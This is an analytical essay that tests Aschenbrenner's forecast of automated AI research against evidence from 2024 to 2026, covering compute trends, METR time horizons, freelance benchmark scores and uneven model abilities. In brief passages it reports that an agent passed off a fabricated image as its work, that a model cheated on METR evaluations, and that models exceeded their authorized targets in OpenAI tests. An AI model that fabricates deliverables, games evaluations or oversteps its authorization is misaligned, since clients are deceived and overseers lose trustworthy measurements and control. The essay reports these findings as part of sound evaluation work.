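Aschenbrenner's more ambitious reply to the objection from uneven abilities is that most of the gaps don't matter. An AI system that can't cut hair or run a biology laboratory could still do AI research, because that work is done entirely on computers. He describes the job as reading papers, thinking of new questions, running experiments to answer them, interpreting the results and starting again. Some of the field's biggest advances were simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. AI companies also know this job better than any other and have the most to gain from automating it. If they succeed, the automated researchers can work on whatever the models still do badly.

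This is partly why the Bayesian Investor reviewer became less worried about the models' poor planning. The reviewer wrote that AI research takes some specialized brilliance, but not abilities as general as a human's.

Aschenbrenner also anticipated the objection in a later chapter. He expected abilities to be "somewhat uneven and peaky", so that a model might be a better programmer than the best engineers and still have blind spots. He thought this would make the eventual result more dramatic, because by the time a model reached human level at its worst research skill, it would be far above human level at the others.

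But research has a weakest skill too. If machines instantly do a share *f* of the work, and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 70% of it would make research about 3.3 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 10 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from the last tenth, which Aschenbrenner concedes might be particularly hard to automate. He sketches a slower timetable that allows for this:

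| Period | AI systems | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | early automated engineers with blind spots | 1.5–2 times |
| 2027–28 | early automated researchers that do over 90% of the work | over 3 times |
| 2028–29 | full automation | over 10 times |

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2027–28 is lower than the formula allows, partly because he expects trouble coordinating so many automated researchers. More importantly, full automation comes a year or two after his headline date in the table. So even by his own account, uneven abilities cause some delay, though he thinks it will be no more than a few years.

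Critics doubt that the remaining skills are minor. *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness* asks why ten thousand copies of GPT-4 couldn't already do AI research if that research is so straightforward and GPT-4 is a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner could answer that the copies were hobbled, but then this defence depends on the first one.

A more specific doubt is whether AI agents can produce new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a 2026 analysis, quotes a description of AI agents as best at software tasks that are easy to check and don't require much originality. Much of AI research fits that description, but choosing a question worth months of computing time does not. The analysis compared various properties of METR's tasks with how difficult they were for AI, and the results left its author somewhat more doubtful that simple, measurable properties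 could explain where agents excel. If they can't, it is hard to predict which parts of research will be automated last.

This defence also narrows Aschenbrenner's forecast, which was for AI that could do any remote job. If only AI research has to be automated by 2027, work such as accounting and customer service would not be automated until the automated researchers had solved the remaining problems. In his slower timetable, that would happen in 2028 at the earliest. The date would depend on how fast research can go when computing power for experiments is scarce, a shortage he considers the most important bottleneck.

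### Why the last gaps might close suddenly

Defenders can also use the critics' example of a job that needs ten skills. A system that lacks two of the skills cannot do the job until developers supply both. On this view, the lack of AI workers in 2024 was weak evidence that there would be none in 2027.

Aschenbrenner predicted a similar jump in the economy and called it a "sonic boom". Businesses need time to rebuild their routines around a model that can do part of a job, whereas a drop-in worker would join the existing routines as a new employee does. Firms might therefore still be adapting to the partial models when the complete one arrived, and the economic value of AI would leap. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Aschenbrenner expected this to hurt companies whose products are wrappers around other firms' models. But when Patel asked whether a laboratory could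 automate its own research first and surprise everyone else, Aschenbrenner thought the change would be more gradual.

The jump is sudden only if the last gaps are easy to close. Suppose the two missing skills each improve from zero by 10 percentage points a year. The system would complete 1% of jobs after one year, 25% after five and 81% after nine, which would give employers plenty of warning. If one new model supplied both skills at once, they would get no warning. Aschenbrenner expects something like this sudden jump, because he believes the missing skills are mostly hobbles. Someone who thinks they require a new way of learning would expect gradual improvement or a longer wait. An employer who counts only completed jobs can't tell whether a system needs one more fix or ten more years, but could find out by testing the two missing skills separately.

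## What has happened since 2024

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so about 30 of its 42 months had passed by December 2026. It is too early to say whether the forecast is right, but there is enough evidence to check whether computing power grew as he expected, whether developers closed the gaps that he and his critics named, and how much remote work AI agents can do alone.

### Compute and efficiency

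An audit in June 2025 compared the essay's numbers with public data. The computation used to train the largest models had grown by roughly half an OOM a year, as Aschenbrenner projected, though unevenly. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about 0.4 OOMs above his trend line, while some of OpenAI's models were 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs below it. The audit estimated that better algorithms had added 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year and unhobbling 0.2 to 0.9. The unhobbling estimate is less reliable because it depends on converting gains on particular tests into equivalent amounts of compute. The largest known training clusters had about 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while his trend implied 300,000.

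The audit did not examine whether abilities rise in proportion to these inputs, which is the step critics dispute. It supports the compute axis of Aschenbrenner's chart for the first year, but not the school-age comparisons beside it.

A scorecard from March 2026 is weaker evidence, because an AI model, Claude, produced its analysis. It lists AI revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had expected a company to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest figure Claude found was $60 billion.

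### The gaps named in 2024

Kannegieter listed things the models of 2024 did badly, and Aschenbrenner listed hobbles he expected developers to remove. The table compares both lists with newer results. Several come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of the company's strongest models. Others come from the leaderboards of Scale Labs, which tests AI models, and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports how agents did on freelance projects. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate by METR, where she works. The reasoning result comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested the model without letting it write out its thoughts.

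| Weakness named in 2024 | Newer evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with long numbers | Agents can run code, so a program can do the sum | Center for AI Safety |
| ARC puzzles (best model 43%, people 84%) | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series | OpenAI |
| Invented citations | Fabrication persists: an agent submitted a fake architectural image | Center for AI Safety |
| Thinking before answering | Solves half of the tasks that take people perhaps 15–40 minutes, even without written reasoning | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* |
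| Memory | Keeps notes and searches its earlier work, in a coding tool | OpenAI |
| Using a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | OpenAI |
| Long independent work | Completes half of software tasks that take people about 12 hours | Cotra |
| Personalization | 79.7% on a test of noticing missing information and asking for it | Scale Labs |

The last row is only a partial match. An agent that asks good questions can find out what a particular employer wants, but it may not remember the answer next month.

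Reasoning improved faster than specialists expected. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that models working without written reasoning might handle tasks that take people more than 7 minutes by 2028, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, found that GPT-6 Astra probably reached the 30-minute level within months. The tests had become nearly too easy for it, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

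Memory has improved in a narrower way. When an agent in OpenAI's coding tool Codex ran out of room in its context window, it used to summarize its work and continue from the summary. Each summary could lose details, such as why an earlier repair had failed. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search the earlier material, a feature it introduced as experimental. This addresses Newman's complaint that models can't set memories aside and bring them back. It does less to answer Patel, who wanted models that improve with practice, because a model can record what went wrong and still lack the skill to fix it.

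OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The newer model is much faster but only modestly more reliable. An agent with its score would still need someone to check its work on ordinary applications.

The fake image came from a bathroom redesign project, for which the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the model. One example can't show how common this is, and the Center for AI Safety did not test legal citations. But a client who trusted the picture would be in much the same position as a lawyer who trusted an invented court case.

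Cheating has also made some test results unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. OpenAI later tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models for only one kind of misconduct, but the results suggest that training can remove at least some of it.

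### How long a task agents can finish

To calculate a time horizon, METR's staff fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human expert would need, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

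By this measure, GPT-2's horizon was about 2 seconds, GPT-4's was 4 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The horizon grew about 120-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. If Aschenbrenner had charted time horizons instead of school ages, the second jump would have matched the first almost two years earlier than he predicted.

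However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Excluding the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the first jump shrinks to about 60-fold (2 seconds to 2 minutes) and the second to 24-fold (30 minutes to 12 hours). If difficulty rises equally fast below and above that range, the second jump was still smaller in February 2026.

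The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) introduced a task set in January with only 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and staff had measured human times for just five of those. Even so, Cotra concluded that her January forecast had been too cautious. She had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below 15, but Opus 4.6 reached half her central guess within weeks.

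The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. He could not rule out that the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which would bias the doubling time.

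*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. A later analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months if growth is exponential. From 12 hours in February 2026, task length would reach about 117 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2027 at the slower rate, or about 490 hours (twelve working weeks) at the faster one.

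Either result would fit the weeks-long projects Aschenbrenner imagined, but only for software and only at a 50% success rate. An early estimate for Opus 4.6 put its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at barely one hour. If that ratio held, an agent at the end of 2027 would have an 80% horizon of between a day and a week of human work. The same analysis found that four curves fit METR's past data about equally well but give very different forecasts, so all of these projections could be far off.

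### How much freelance work agents can do

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether AI can do a remote worker's job. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models, data analysis and web apps. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which at least two say yes.

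When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The newest scores from Scale Labs are 21.25% for Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Fable 5.1. The top two differ by one project out of 240.

Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent to criticize the work until it was good enough or the money ran out. Aschenbrenner would call these changes unhobbling. The gains are still real, because an employer could make the same changes, but they are a poor measure of how much the underlying models improved.

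In roughly 14 months, the best agent went from about one success for every 39 failures to about one for every four. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, the best agent would complete about 70% of the projects by the end of 2027. This is a rough guess from two data points, and the projects that agents still fail may be harder than the ones they have completed.

A score of 70% would still not cover all remote work, because the index excludes work that needs direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected scores on such tests to rise with real usefulness. But they argued that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The freelancer in these projects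 receives a brief and delivers files, whereas Aschenbrenner's remote worker also has to learn a company's habits, notice when a request has changed and ask the right colleague about it.

So far clients have kept hiring people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. That pattern is more consistent with agents assisting freelancers than replacing them, though larger projects for some workers could hide losses for others.

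### Why the two measures disagree

Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, slightly longer than the median project in the Remote Labor Index. If that horizon carried over to freelance work, the model should have completed about half of the projects, but it completed 4.17%.

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the index, but the method did not work because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. Agents did no worse on freelance projects that take people longer, and perhaps did slightly better. They could finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The center linked this result to the "jagged frontier" of AI abilities.

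Software is also easier to check automatically. A client judges an animation or a floor plan as a whole, and one bad part can make it unusable. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the early agents' failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work. (A project could fail for several reasons.)

The center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge gave higher rates than people did: 17.9% instead of 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% instead of 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models almost correctly. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI judges use 3D software about as badly as the agents they grade. This limits how fast developers can improve AI at this kind of work, since a flawed judge would reward flawed work during training.

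On METR's time-horizon measure, the jump from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, yet Opus 4.6 was still far from being a general remote worker. This mismatch counts against measuring AI progress on any single scale. Time horizons describe progress in software and don't transfer to other jobs.

### How uneven the models still are

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers when it released the model. No ordinary high-schooler, and few professional mathematicians, could match that record. But the same model scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive reasoning about images and video, and completed about a fifth of the freelance projects.

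These percentages don't measure jaggedness as Morris and colleagues defined it, because their index compares each score with the average and spread of human scores. A score of 53.6% on a test that most people find hard could be a better result than 98% on an easy one. The freelance projects do have a human standard, since a professional completed each one. They show a real weakness, although each professional worked in their own specialty and no single freelancer could complete all 240.

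Models' abilities are also uneven within AI research, the job that matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new METR results on skills relevant to that job. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's employees considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

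Those two tasks are a small sample of research judgment, and a design that METR can't use might still interest another laboratory. But they fit Karpathy's explanation that training helps most where a program can check the answer. It may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice, and until then developers have little basis for rewarding the model.

Weak judgment has not stopped AI from speeding up research. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In his slower timetable, Aschenbrenner predicted that automated engineers with blind spots would multiply the pace by 1.5 to 2 in 2026–27. If the METR estimate is right, that part of his forecast is on schedule, even though models cannot yet do the whole job. In his next stage, they do more than 90% of the work, which would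 have to include at least some of the judgment that METR tested.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that AI abilities are very uneven. The researchers collected more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI on over 6,000 job tasks. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which models suddenly master a narrow group of tasks while the rest stay out of reach, and concluded that abilities mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once. The study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it leaves out the animation, 3D design and music on which AI agents doing freelance work often fail. For office writing and analysis, though, the results give employers reason to expect gradual warning of what AI will be able to do next.

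Another response to unevenness is to replace the single grade with a profile. The Center for AI Safety attempted this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores models in separate categories such as auditory processing and long-term memory storage. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. The category scores show what a model lacks, which a single label like "smart high-schooler" does not, but the total averages them again. If the total kept rising by 30 percentage points every 29 months, it would reach 100% in early 2029, more than a year after Aschenbrenner's date. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and a category that depends on a new way of learning could delay that further.
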